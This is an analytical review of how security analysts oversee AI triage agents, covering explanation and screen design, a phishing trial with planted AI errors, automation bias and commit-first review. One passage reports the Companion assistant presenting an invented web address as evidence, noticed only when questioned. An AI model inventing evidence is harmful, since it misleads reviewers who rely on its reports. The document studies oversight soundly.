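Analysts changed none of the 38 benign verdicts. All of those verdicts may have been correct, but any missed attack would be among them. The study has no independent record of which alerts were attacks, so it can't show whether the analysts were right. They had also read the Companion's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement isn't a separate check on it.

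Using the Companion was also voluntary. Analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly. Managers had selected experienced analysts, who had reason to be careful because they were using an unofficial tool at their own risk. The researchers suggest that analysts might trust the tool differently if managers formally approved it.

### Questions, instructions and time

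Analysts sent the Companion a message after the opening request on only 17 of the 108 tickets, although the researchers had expected them to correct it in conversation. The analysts most often asked for raw evidence or a different format. On another 14 tickets, they restarted the investigation in a new thread, usually with different instructions.

In one case, the Companion flagged a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked just like the real ones in the draft, and the analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from. Since analysts seldom ask such questions, a screen should show the source of each claim by default.

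Analysts made more use of the editable instructions. The median similarity between draft and report was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that used instructions written by an analyst, and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original default. It was 94.2% on the remaining 15, which used a revised default that changed only the report's layout.

These figures suggest that the layout affects how much of a draft analysts keep. They are weak evidence of trust, though, because analysts have less to edit when a draft already follows the format they like, even if the draft is no more accurate.

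The three main users' median times from loading a ticket to closing it were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers estimate that the Companion saved these analysts 30% to 50% of their time, but they had no records of how long manual tickets took and relied on the analysts' recollections. The recorded times also include interruptions. One of the three analysts had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand, but took longer than that with the Companion.

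### Studies of explanations

The Companion study didn't isolate the effect of explanations. Earlier research on explanations mostly concerned scoring models, which can't describe their reasoning in words. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a log entry for a failed login by a non-existent user called "admin". LIME highlights phrases such as "Failed password" and "invalid user", and SHAP gives each feature a number. An analyst would have noticed those words anyway, and still wouldn't know whether the login was an attack or a typing mistake.

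*More Questions than Answers?* (2024) reports mixed reactions after researchers added both methods to a security tool. Users liked having any explanation at all, and some spotted odd behaviour in the model. But analysts found it burdensome to inspect the highlighted words in each file, and some confused the explanation with the model itself. The two methods sometimes disagreed, which the researchers thought could make people distrust the model's output.

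Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners between late 2021 and September 2022 about four kinds of explanation (*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*). Sixteen thought it would help to see similar past cases, and the same number wanted the relevant history of the file or address. Fifteen favoured highlighted features and 14 a confidence score. Ten wanted explanations to help them judge whether the model was correct, and nine to help them understand the event. No participant said a confidence score would help them understand the event.

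These are opinions about what would be useful, and some participants had doubts. One worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. Two thought none of the four kinds would meet their needs.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were consistently willing to accept AI output, even from a less accurate model, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The researchers treat this mainly as a reason to provide better explanations, but they also warn that tier 1 analysts could blindly trust an authoritative explanation they don't fully understand.

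One proposal is to adjust the amount of detail to the analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. A tier 1 analyst would see a short summary and a recommended action, while a tier 3 analyst could open technical logs and details of the model. This would reduce overload but leave the least experienced analysts with the least material for checking the AI.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports an experiment that measured decisions as well as opinions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. A standard questionnaire measured workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

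| Style | What participants saw | Correct | Time | Workload | Changed first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A probability bar and colours | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | Two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | A confidence bar, with reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

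A counterfactual explanation might be that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a threat list. Some counterfactual explanations included sliders for trying other values. Participants did significantly better with counterfactual and hybrid explanations than with confidence or written reasons alone, but the difference between counterfactual and hybrid explanations could have been due to chance. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

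The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any style was better than none. Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, participants could have scored higher just by following them more often, and the experiment would provide little evidence about catching errors. The alerts took about 20 seconds each, whereas tickets in the university's SOC took several minutes or longer. Rajhans, who works at Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design guidelines preliminary because the sample was small.

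### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Some explanations help a reviewer find out whether a verdict is wrong, while others only make the verdict more convincing. The difference is often whether the explanation points the reviewer to a record that the agent didn't write.

Suppose the screen shows, for the clerk's mailbox, "The timing and the forwarding pattern strongly suggest an account takeover." That would sound just as reasonable if the agent had invented the foreign sign-in. If the screen instead shows "This was the first foreign sign-in in ninety days", with a link to the search and its results, a reviewer can check in a few seconds whether the agent searched the right account and period.

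Screenshots, links to log entries and lists of the agent's searches make a verdict easier to check. A counterfactual helps if it names a fact that the reviewer can look up or ask about. Fluent written reasons mainly make the verdict more convincing unless each claim has a source. Highlighted words help partly, because they direct the reviewer to part of a real record but leave out everything the agent never retrieved.

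Analysts' ratings can't establish whether an explanation helps reviewers judge a verdict or just persuades them to accept it. Ndichu and colleagues' system, PAIEL, gives a language model extra information about network events and asks it to explain them. Analysts rated its explanations as more accurate and actionable than a baseline model's, but they might also have rated a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict highly. A better experiment would include some wrong verdicts and measure how often reviewers reject them and how long the reviewers take.

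The effort of checking matters because people look for shortcuts. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), some participants dealing with simulated attacks ignored the explanation display because they could get the information from the logs. One said, "I'm choosing the shortest way," but also wondered whether he had missed an attack by not checking the display. The participants were lay users, not analysts, but Ndichu and colleagues list similar barriers in SOCs, including explanations that sit outside the tools analysts already use and formats that don't correspond to security concepts.

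### Showing confidence and uncertainty

A confidence score is easy to misread. A benign verdict marked "90% confident" may mean a 10% chance of an attack, which is above the escalation threshold at a ten-to-one cost ratio. A practitioner interviewed by Mink and colleagues suggested manually investigating anything below 70% certainty. Applied to benign verdicts, that policy would let an agent close an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack.

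A screen can avoid this by showing the chance of an attack whatever the verdict. If the centre has tested the scores against outcomes, the screen can also show the record behind the number, such as "of 200 past alerts with a similar score, 9 were attacks". Otherwise, the screen should leave the number out.

Knowing why the agent is uncertain is often more useful than knowing how uncertain it is. Rajhans recommends messages that state a specific weakness, such as a type of device missing from the training data. In the clerk's case, the analyst can do little with "uncertain", but after reading "no record shows whether she made this rule" would know to phone her.

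Uncertainty can also get lost between the agent and the final report. On 26 of the university's tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statement of doubt and closed the alert as benign. That is fine if the analyst had resolved the doubt, but the report would read the same if they had ignored it. A screen could require the analyst to answer the open question briefly before deleting it. Sometimes the analyst never sees the uncertainty. *PROVEX* (2025), a tool that explains intrusion alerts, calculates the uncertainty of each link in its explanations but doesn't include it in the analyst's report.

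### A layout for the clerk's mailbox

These findings suggest a screen for the forwarding-rule alert. The table gives its contents from top to bottom.

| Part of the screen | What it shows in the clerk's case |
|---|---|
| Events | Foreign sign-in at 02:40 and new forwarding rule at 02:51, each with its log entry and a screenshot of the source |
| Open question | "No record shows whether the clerk made this rule. Call her on the number already on file." |
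| Searches | The account name, period and number of results for each search, with empty results marked; below them, systems not searched |
| Evidence on both sides | For an attack: first foreign sign-in in ninety days. Against: correct password, and she may be travelling |
| Verdict | "Probably malicious. Would change if the clerk confirms the sign-in and the rule." Fuller reasons are one click away |
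| Proposed actions | Block outside forwarding; end the foreign session; lock the account. Each has its own approve and reject buttons |
| Reviewer's input | Ask a question, record the phone call, rerun the investigation, correct the verdict with a reason |

The events come with screenshots because analysts at the university accepted screenshots after refusing text that was correct. Each claim links to its source so that an invented sign-in would stand out as having none. The open question is near the top because a person has to answer it, and local knowledge settled many of the Companion's uncertain verdicts.

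The screen shows evidence on both sides, which Rajhans also recommends and the university's tickets support. Most of the outright conflicts there came from weighing a malicious signature against a clean reputation, and an analyst can do that more easily with both on the screen. The verdict comes after the evidence, though a centre could go further and hide it until the analyst has recorded a view. The counterfactual is a single sentence because the fuller version in Rajhans's experiment produced the highest workload. The screen has no confidence score, on the assumption that the centre hasn't yet tested the agent's scores.

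Each action has its own button because analysts often kept the Companion's findings while deleting its recommendation. The reviewer might block the forwarding immediately and leave the account open until the clerk answers the phone.

Analysts could rearrange the screen and change the report format, since analysts at the university kept more of a draft when they had shaped it themselves. But they shouldn't be able to remove the list of searches or the open question. An analyst in a hurry might remove both as clutter, and then the next reviewer couldn't see what the agent had left out.

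Nobody has tested this layout as a whole, and its value would depend most on how well it works for benign verdicts. If the agent had searched for the clerk's full name instead of her account name and then closed the alert as benign, the list of searches would show zero sign-ins in ninety days for someone who signs in every working day. A reviewer who read that line would know the search had failed and could rerun it with the right name.

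## Whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes

A well-designed screen can show a reviewer an agent's error, but the reviewer still has to notice it. Measuring how often reviewers notice errors requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, and records from working SOCs rarely show that. At the university's SOC, for example, analysts changed none of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts, but nobody knows whether any of them were wrong.

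The gap extends beyond alert triage. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that rely on public information, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible practice in that field. It cites only one directly relevant piece of evidence, a test in which ten expert reviewers judged deceptive threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

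### A trial with planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides much better evidence for security operations. Bono works at Microsoft and tested the company's Phishing Triage Agent, which judges emails that employees report as suspicious. (Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into actions such as giving away a password or opening a harmful file.) The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. About a quarter had less than a year's experience, and about a third had more than three years.

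The test emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts graded 11 as malicious and 82 as harmless. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes for the analysts to catch. To create a missed attack, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to benign, and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, he attached the agent's reasoning about a real Microsoft 365 message to a fake one. He made ten missed attacks this way and five false alarms by a similar method, and checked that no detail in an explanation obviously contradicted the email.

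Each analyst judged 25 emails. The AI's verdict was correct for 4 attacks and 19 harmless emails. The other two verdicts were planted errors, one missed attack and one false alarm. The AI's precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of attacks it caught) were therefore both 80%. Bono says both figures are close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

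He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | What they saw of the AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | The five the AI called malicious, then the rest | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | The five the AI called malicious, then the rest | Its verdict on each email, a short explanation and its typical accuracy |

For each email, analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the message text, its links and safe copies of any attachments. They had to answer "malicious" or "non-malicious" and couldn't go back. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email. Analysts who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on how they ranked for speed and points combined.

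The Aware group was told that about 80% of the AI's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. An analyst who believed the second figure would expect one attack among the 20 emails the AI called benign, and there was one.

### What the speed figures measure

In the trial, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of work, and their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77% higher.

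Both figures assume the resolve-benign rule, but nobody in the trial worked that way. The Aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then combined their answers on the flagged emails with the AI's verdicts on the rest. Much of the speed gain comes from this calculation. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, an analyst without AI reads eight or nine emails for every attack, while an analyst who sees only the emails flagged by a perfect filter reads one. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this filtering and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

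The headline figures also apply only if the AI makes no mistakes, as was the case with the original 93 emails. Analysts then see only malicious emails, so they can't raise a false alarm and their precision is automatically 100%. If the AI's precision and recall are both 80%, the speed gain falls to 5 times, or to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious. The gain in F1 falls to 48%.

Recall in that more realistic case was 70%, compared with 79% for the Control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the difference at 4 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant, and concludes that the productivity gains came without a loss of protection. But one of his research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow margin of manual work, such as 3 points. His estimate is outside that margin, and the trial was too small to rule out a larger loss.

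Earlier randomised trials tested Microsoft's Security Copilot, a more general assistant. Bono, who worked on those trials with Edelman and colleagues in 2024, cites them as evidence of faster and more accurate work. These gains help a centre that has more alerts than it can examine, but they don't show that analysts catch the AI's mistakes, because an analyst who accepted every verdict without reading it would work fastest and be exactly as accurate as the AI.

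### What analysts did with the planted errors

The answers to individual emails are more informative about oversight. The table gives the share of analysts who called each kind of email malicious. Some entries are 100% minus the figure Bono reports.

| Email | AI's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted false alarm) | 54% | 48% |
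| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Attack | Benign (planted missed attack) | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that the AI had been set up to miss, while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same attacks. Given the group sizes, that is about 26 of 56 analysts compared with 9 of 52. The difference of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although by a rough calculation the plausible range is 12 to 46 points.

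The planted false alarms had no such clear effect. The Aware group wrongly confirmed 54% of them, while the Control group wrongly called 48% of the same emails malicious, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.57). Bono concludes that analysts weren't "rubber-stamping" the AI's malicious verdicts, and notes that the Aware group spent 53% more time than the Control group on each malicious email, which suggests that they investigated the flagged emails. This is reasonable evidence against blind acceptance, but the sample is too small to rule out that the false alarms raised the error rate on these emails by 25 percentage points.

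The 29-point difference can't be attributed to the verdicts alone. The Aware group also saw the emails in a different order, with the flagged ones first and then a run of 20 in which only one was malicious. Analysts may have relaxed during that run, or the remaining emails may have seemed harmless after five suspicious ones. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results on the planted errors would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report them. The distinction hardly matters under the resolve-benign rule, but it matters a good deal to anyone designing a review queue, who has to decide whether to change the order or hide the verdicts.

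### Less able to see an attack, or less willing to report one?

A reviewer who misses more attacks may have become worse at recognising them or require more evidence before calling anything malicious. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Engineers and psychologists developed it for tasks such as finding an aircraft on a noisy radar screen.

The theory assumes that each email seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Attacks seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, since some attacks look ordinary and some harmless emails look odd. The reviewer calls an email malicious if its apparent suspiciousness exceeds a personal threshold, or criterion. The distance between the average suspiciousness of attacks and that of harmless emails, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The position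 of the threshold is called c, which is negative for a reviewer who readily calls emails malicious and positive for one who needs more convincing.

Both can be calculated from the hit rate H (the share of attacks that the reviewer calls malicious) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless emails that the reviewer calls malicious):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table applies the formulas to the emails the AI labeled benign.

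| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 1.3 | −0.28 |
| Aware group | 54% | 14% | 1.2 | +0.49 |

Analysts who saw the AI's benign verdicts could apparently still tell attacks from harmless emails about as well as the other group, but they were much less willing to call an email malicious. Their threshold for doing so was about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher.

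These values were calculated from group percentages and don't appear in Bono's paper. A proper analysis would use each person's answers, and each person judged only one planted missed attack. The difference between the two d′ values is uncertain by about half a unit either way, so the verdicts may also have somewhat reduced the ability to discriminate. The change in threshold is too large to dismiss easily.

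The analysts had good reason to move their thresholds. They knew that 95% of the AI's benign verdicts were right, and it should take more evidence to flag an email that is probably harmless. Under the trial's scoring, the Aware group's answers on those 20 emails would earn about 18.5 of the 23 available points, compared with 15.7 for the Control group's. The Control group's extra suspicion would have earned a higher score only if a missed attack had been weighted more than about 14 times as heavily as a false alarm, but the trial weighted it four times as heavily.

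Whether the Aware group relied too much on the AI therefore depends on what a missed attack costs. Their caution about raising false alarms was sensible under the four-to-one ratio in Bono's payment scheme. A SOC where one hijacked mailbox can cost as much as a thousand false alarms would want its reviewers to be far more suspicious, but they may not be unless someone tells them the ratio.

Greater suspicion also has limits. With a d′ of 1.2, a reviewer who wanted to catch 95% of the attacks would have to flag about two-thirds of the harmless emails as malicious. The reviewer can't fix that by changing the threshold and needs evidence that makes attacks easier to tell from harmless emails, such as a call to the supposed sender.

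### A thousand reported emails

Suppose a company's employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of which are malicious, and the AI has 80% precision and 80% recall. It labels 120 emails malicious, of which 96 are attacks and 24 are false alarms. It closes the other 880 as benign, though 24 of them are attacks.

If analysts review those 880 emails while seeing the AI's verdicts, they catch 54% of the 24 missed attacks, or about 13. They also call 14% of the 856 harmless emails malicious, which adds about 120 false alarms.

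The review takes about 26 hours if the times in Bono's paper are in minutes, not seconds as printed. The paper lists the Aware group's times as 2.8 seconds per malicious email, 1.8 seconds per harmless email and 50.5 seconds on the "full corpus". Five emails at 2.8 and twenty at 1.8 add up to 50, so the last figure must be the time for all 25 emails. Nobody could open the folders and judge 25 emails in 50 seconds, so the times are almost certainly in minutes.

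The next table applies the trial's percentages to five ways of dividing the work. The calculation assumes analysts would behave the same way under all five, although the trial tested only the last two.

| Arrangement | Attacks found, of 120 | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts review only its malicious verdicts (resolve-benign) | 84 | 13 | 6 |
| Analysts review only its benign verdicts | 109 | 144 | 26 |
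| Analysts review all its verdicts | 97 | 133 | 32 |
| Analysts work without AI | 99 | 311 | 39 |

Bono concludes that there is "little benefit" in showing analysts the emails that the AI judged benign, because analysts mostly agree with the AI. He calls the resolve-benign rule an optimal balance between productivity and protection. The claim about productivity is well supported, since reviewing the malicious verdicts confirms about 14 attacks an hour, while reviewing the benign ones finds about one every two hours.

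It is much less convincing as a statement about protection. The 13 recovered attacks are more than half of those the AI missed. If clearing each of the 120 false alarms takes another 15 minutes, the total is about 56 hours, or a little over four hours per recovered attack. At $60 an hour, each recovered attack costs about $260. If one missed phishing email in fifty led to a diverted payment of $15,000, the average loss per missed email would be $300, and the review would pay for itself. A company whose reported phishing is mostly crude and rarely succeeds might reasonably decide against the review.

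The review that Bono recommends can also make the AI's results worse, which the speed figures don't measure. Analysts rejected 12% of the AI's correct malicious verdicts. On 1,000 emails, they would remove 11 false alarms but dismiss about 12 real attacks that the AI had caught. If a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm, the company would be better off, on these figures, quarantining everything the AI flagged. A company's own analysts might do better, because the participants could not phone an employee and knew nothing about the company's usual correspondents.

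In the conclusion, Bono also treats the analysts' low suspicion as fixed. Without the AI's verdicts, analysts would have found about 20 of the 24 missed attacks in the same 880 emails, but they would also have raised 300 false alarms and spent about 35 hours on the work. Review recovered so few of the missed attacks partly because of how the trial presented the emails, which a centre can change.

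### How far the trial can be trusted

Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and the resolve-benign rule he recommends matches how the product already works. He reports the unfavourable result on missed attacks in full, and he had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate it. The favourable claims about protection deserve more caution.

The planted errors may have been easier to catch than real ones. The AI had originally recognised all of the attacks involved, so the evidence was there to find. The Control group caught 83% of them and 82% of the other attacks, which confirms that they were no harder than usual. The overlapping errors in the ALERT-BENCH test suggest that an attack the AI really misses is more likely to fool a person too. If so, reviewers in a working centre would recover fewer than 13 of the 24. An invented explanation could also be less convincing than one the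 agent had produced for its own mistake.

The trial covered one task in one session of about an hour, with analysts who were using the agent for the first time. Someone who has agreed with thousands of correct verdicts might check less carefully than a newcomer who has just read that 5% of the agent's verdicts are wrong. A real case, such as the clerk's mailbox, also has more to investigate than a single email, which gives the reviewer more chances to find the error or overlook it.

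### Other experiments on advice and trust

Of the experiments covered here, the previous one measures most directly whether security analysts catch planted errors, but a recent study also deliberately gave people wrong advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) asked 57 master's students in computer science how likely attackers were to exploit particular software flaws. Each student read eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, giving 456 judgements in all.

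Every report ended with a recommendation to rate the likelihood as medium or high. The researchers attributed each recommendation either to a human analyst with more than 15 years' experience or to "HackHunter", described as an established algorithm with high accuracy. They also reversed half of the recommendations, swapping the Dutch centre's medium and high ratings. The students didn't know which recommendations were wrong.

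Students had roughly twice the odds of disagreeing with advice when it was labeled as coming from the AI rather than the human expert, even though the content was the same (odds ratio 1.9, p = 0.001). Their odds of disagreeing were about 1.4 times as high when the advice was wrong, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing that other students had, and van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that they were better at identifying the wrong recommendations.

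The students' distrust of the AI does not necessarily contradict the phishing trial, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Bono compared an AI's verdict with no verdict, while the Dutch study compared an AI's advice with an expert's. People can rely on an AI but rely more on an expert.

In both experiments, information about the source of the advice changed how readily people agreed with it, but there was little evidence that it helped them tell right advice from wrong. If a centre responds to automation bias by telling analysts to distrust the AI, they may therefore disagree more often with its correct verdicts as well as its wrong ones.

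The Dutch experiment can't prove this. The estimate for wrong advice is compatible with anything from no effect to a doubling of the odds. The line between medium and high likelihood is also a matter of judgement, so some of the "wrong" advice was only slightly wrong. The main analysis doesn't account for differences between students, although each student made eight judgements. Van Gerwen and colleagues call the study preliminary and say it needs repeating with professionals.

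Trust may also depend on what happens early. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants worked through simulated alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. Some accepted more recommendations and decided faster as the session went on, often calling their decisions "obvious". Others met an error early and kept checking and overriding the AI even after it had become reliable. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, and moved towards automatic acceptance sooner when the AI often expressed high confidence.

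These patterns are plausible, but the evidence is weak. The paper's text doesn't give the number of participants, the acceptance rates or any statistical test. It also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same AI behaviour. If so, everyone met the misleading recommendations at the same point, and those who became sceptical may have noticed the errors or been suspicious to begin with. Testing whether early errors cause lasting distrust would require an experiment that varied when the errors occurred.

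Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups of master's students on six security tasks. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The second group did better on most of the easy and medium tasks; 88% recognised one legitimate email as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. On one of the hard questions, several students with a language model chose the wrong defence.

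The paper warns of automation bias and suggests that resilient people, who recover well from stress, benefit more from AI. Neither claim has much support. Pekaric and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how often students accepted a wrong answer. Resilience correlated strongly with accuracy in the group of ten (r = 0.86), but the students' resilience scores were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. The 88% also can't be a share of all ten people, because it would mean 8.8 of them, so some probably didn't answer. The study supports the modest claim that a language model can help students with textbook security questions.

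Rajhans's comparison of explanation styles provides a little evidence about checking. When the screen showed only a confidence display, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

Research outside security offers far more data on how people perform with AI, though little of it concerns rare attacks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better on average than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

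The phishing trial fits this pattern. Under the trial's scoring, the AI's verdicts would have earned 35 of the 40 points available for a full queue, compared with about 33 for the Aware group's answers and about 29 for the Control group's. All three found between 80% and 82% of the attacks, so the difference came almost entirely from false alarms. Analysts with AI raised fewer than half as many false alarms as analysts without it, but still about three times as many as the AI. The AI's score depends on the 80% accuracy that Bono built into the queue, so it isn't an independent measurement of the product.

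This comparison explains how an AI can improve analysts' work even when they oversee it poorly. Most of the AI's verdicts are right, so following them makes analysts more accurate overall. But the habit of following them also makes analysts less likely to object when the AI is wrong. A centre that measures only its analysts' overall accuracy with AI will see the improvement but not how often they miss the AI's mistakes.

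An average over hundreds of experiments can't predict the result in a particular SOC. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results varied widely, and their comparison with AI alone uses only a small part of the data. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes the conclusion more credible, because it reached the same conclusion by conventional methods from an almost entirely different set of studies, which mostly used older kinds of AI. It also found that the combination did better than either alone where people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

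In the newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The hypothesis would make sense in a SOC, where an analyst can learn things that the agent can't. In the phishing trial, by contrast, the analyst and the AI judged the same email from much the same evidence, and the analysts couldn't call the recipient.

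## Keeping reviewers able to catch mistakes

The phishing trial lasted about an hour, but a security operations centre needs people who can keep checking for months, through thousands of verdicts that are almost all correct. Staying alert is harder when errors are rare and false alarms are frequent, and analysts may also lose skills they no longer use.

### Rare attacks

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant would have seen only about three attacks at that rate. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically, so each halving of the attack rate lowered it by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that stops most attacks makes the person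 checking the remaining messages more likely to miss the attacks that get through.

Research on baggage X-rays suggests how this happens. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so at least part of the change is a higher threshold for reporting anything, as in the phishing trial. An analyst might similarly open fewer logs before accepting a "benign" verdict.

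A good triage agent rarely makes errors. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is an attack and the agent catches 90% of attacks. Then about one in 10,000 of its benign verdicts is a missed attack. An analyst who checks 32 benign verdicts a shift would encounter one about every 310 shifts, which is less than once in a working year.

### False alarms

Several researchers have argued that high false-alarm rates make analysts perform worse. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) observed that nobody had tested this claim, and they ran an experiment to test it. Fifty-two volunteers at a university in North Carolina played junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each of 50 "impossible traveller" alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alerts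 were or whether their answers were right.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| All alerts judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole set | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The fall from 80% to 33% comes mostly from the different mix of alerts each group reviewed. The second group had 43 false alarms, compared with 25 in the first, and only seven attacks. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the first group escalated 28% of its false alarms and the second 23%.

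The experiment therefore doesn't show that false alarms made people worse at judging alerts. The second group's average detection rate was lower (69%, compared with 78%), but that difference could be chance, and the study was too small to rule out a real loss. The second group also took 40% longer, which is a much clearer effect.

If 86% of the alerts in a queue are false alarms, the base rate of attacks is 14%, so this experiment and Sawyer and Hancock's varied much the same quantity. Layman and Roden suggest that detection may suffer noticeably only when attacks are much rarer than 14%. In most SOCs, they are far rarer than that.

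### Skills that analysts stop using

Running searches is part of how an analyst learns which logs are unreliable and what an ordinary night looks like. If the agent runs all the searches, the analyst may get worse at searching, and a new recruit may never learn these things.

This is a reasonable expectation, but an hour-long experiment can't test it. To measure skill loss, a centre would have to test the same analysts without AI before it introduces the agent and at intervals afterwards, ideally alongside analysts who never use an agent. Without these measurements, a claim that analysts will lose a certain amount of skill by a certain year is a forecast.

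Working with an AI may also teach people something false. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes two experiments that Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues ran with physicians. An AI misclassified fictitious patients by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians saw evidence of how the patients fared but didn't notice the error. In one experiment the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the physicians missed that too. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

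### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

None of the experiments below tested a remedy on working security analysts. The evidence for most remedies comes from other kinds of work, such as airport screening and simulated breast screening, or from laboratory tasks with students and online workers.

In commit-first review, the analyst examines the alert and records a verdict before seeing the AI's verdict. The analyst can change their verdict afterwards, but the original stays on file.

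*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the main experimental support for this approach, although it cites earlier work that also found better decisions when people judged first. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think harder, which had them answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

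The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Correct | Followed the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| The three "think harder" designs combined | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people who had never seen its advice still did much better. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with the designs (57%) as with immediate advice (56%). Participants found the designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to those that protected them best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

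The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think before they accept advice, but it doesn't favor commit-first review over the other two designs. Later studies often use the commit-first sequence for another purpose. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction, read an AI's advice and predict again, so that researchers can measure how much the advice changed their predictions. Since everyone predicts first, the study can't show whether predicting first helps.

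A SOC could also use the sequence to measure how the agent's verdicts affect analysts' answers. Suppose an analyst marks the clerk's forwarding rule as malicious, then changes the answer after seeing the agent's "benign" verdict. An ordinary log would show only that the analyst and the agent agreed. If the first answer is also recorded, software can send every change from malicious to benign to a second analyst, and a manager can later count how many of the abandoned answers were right.

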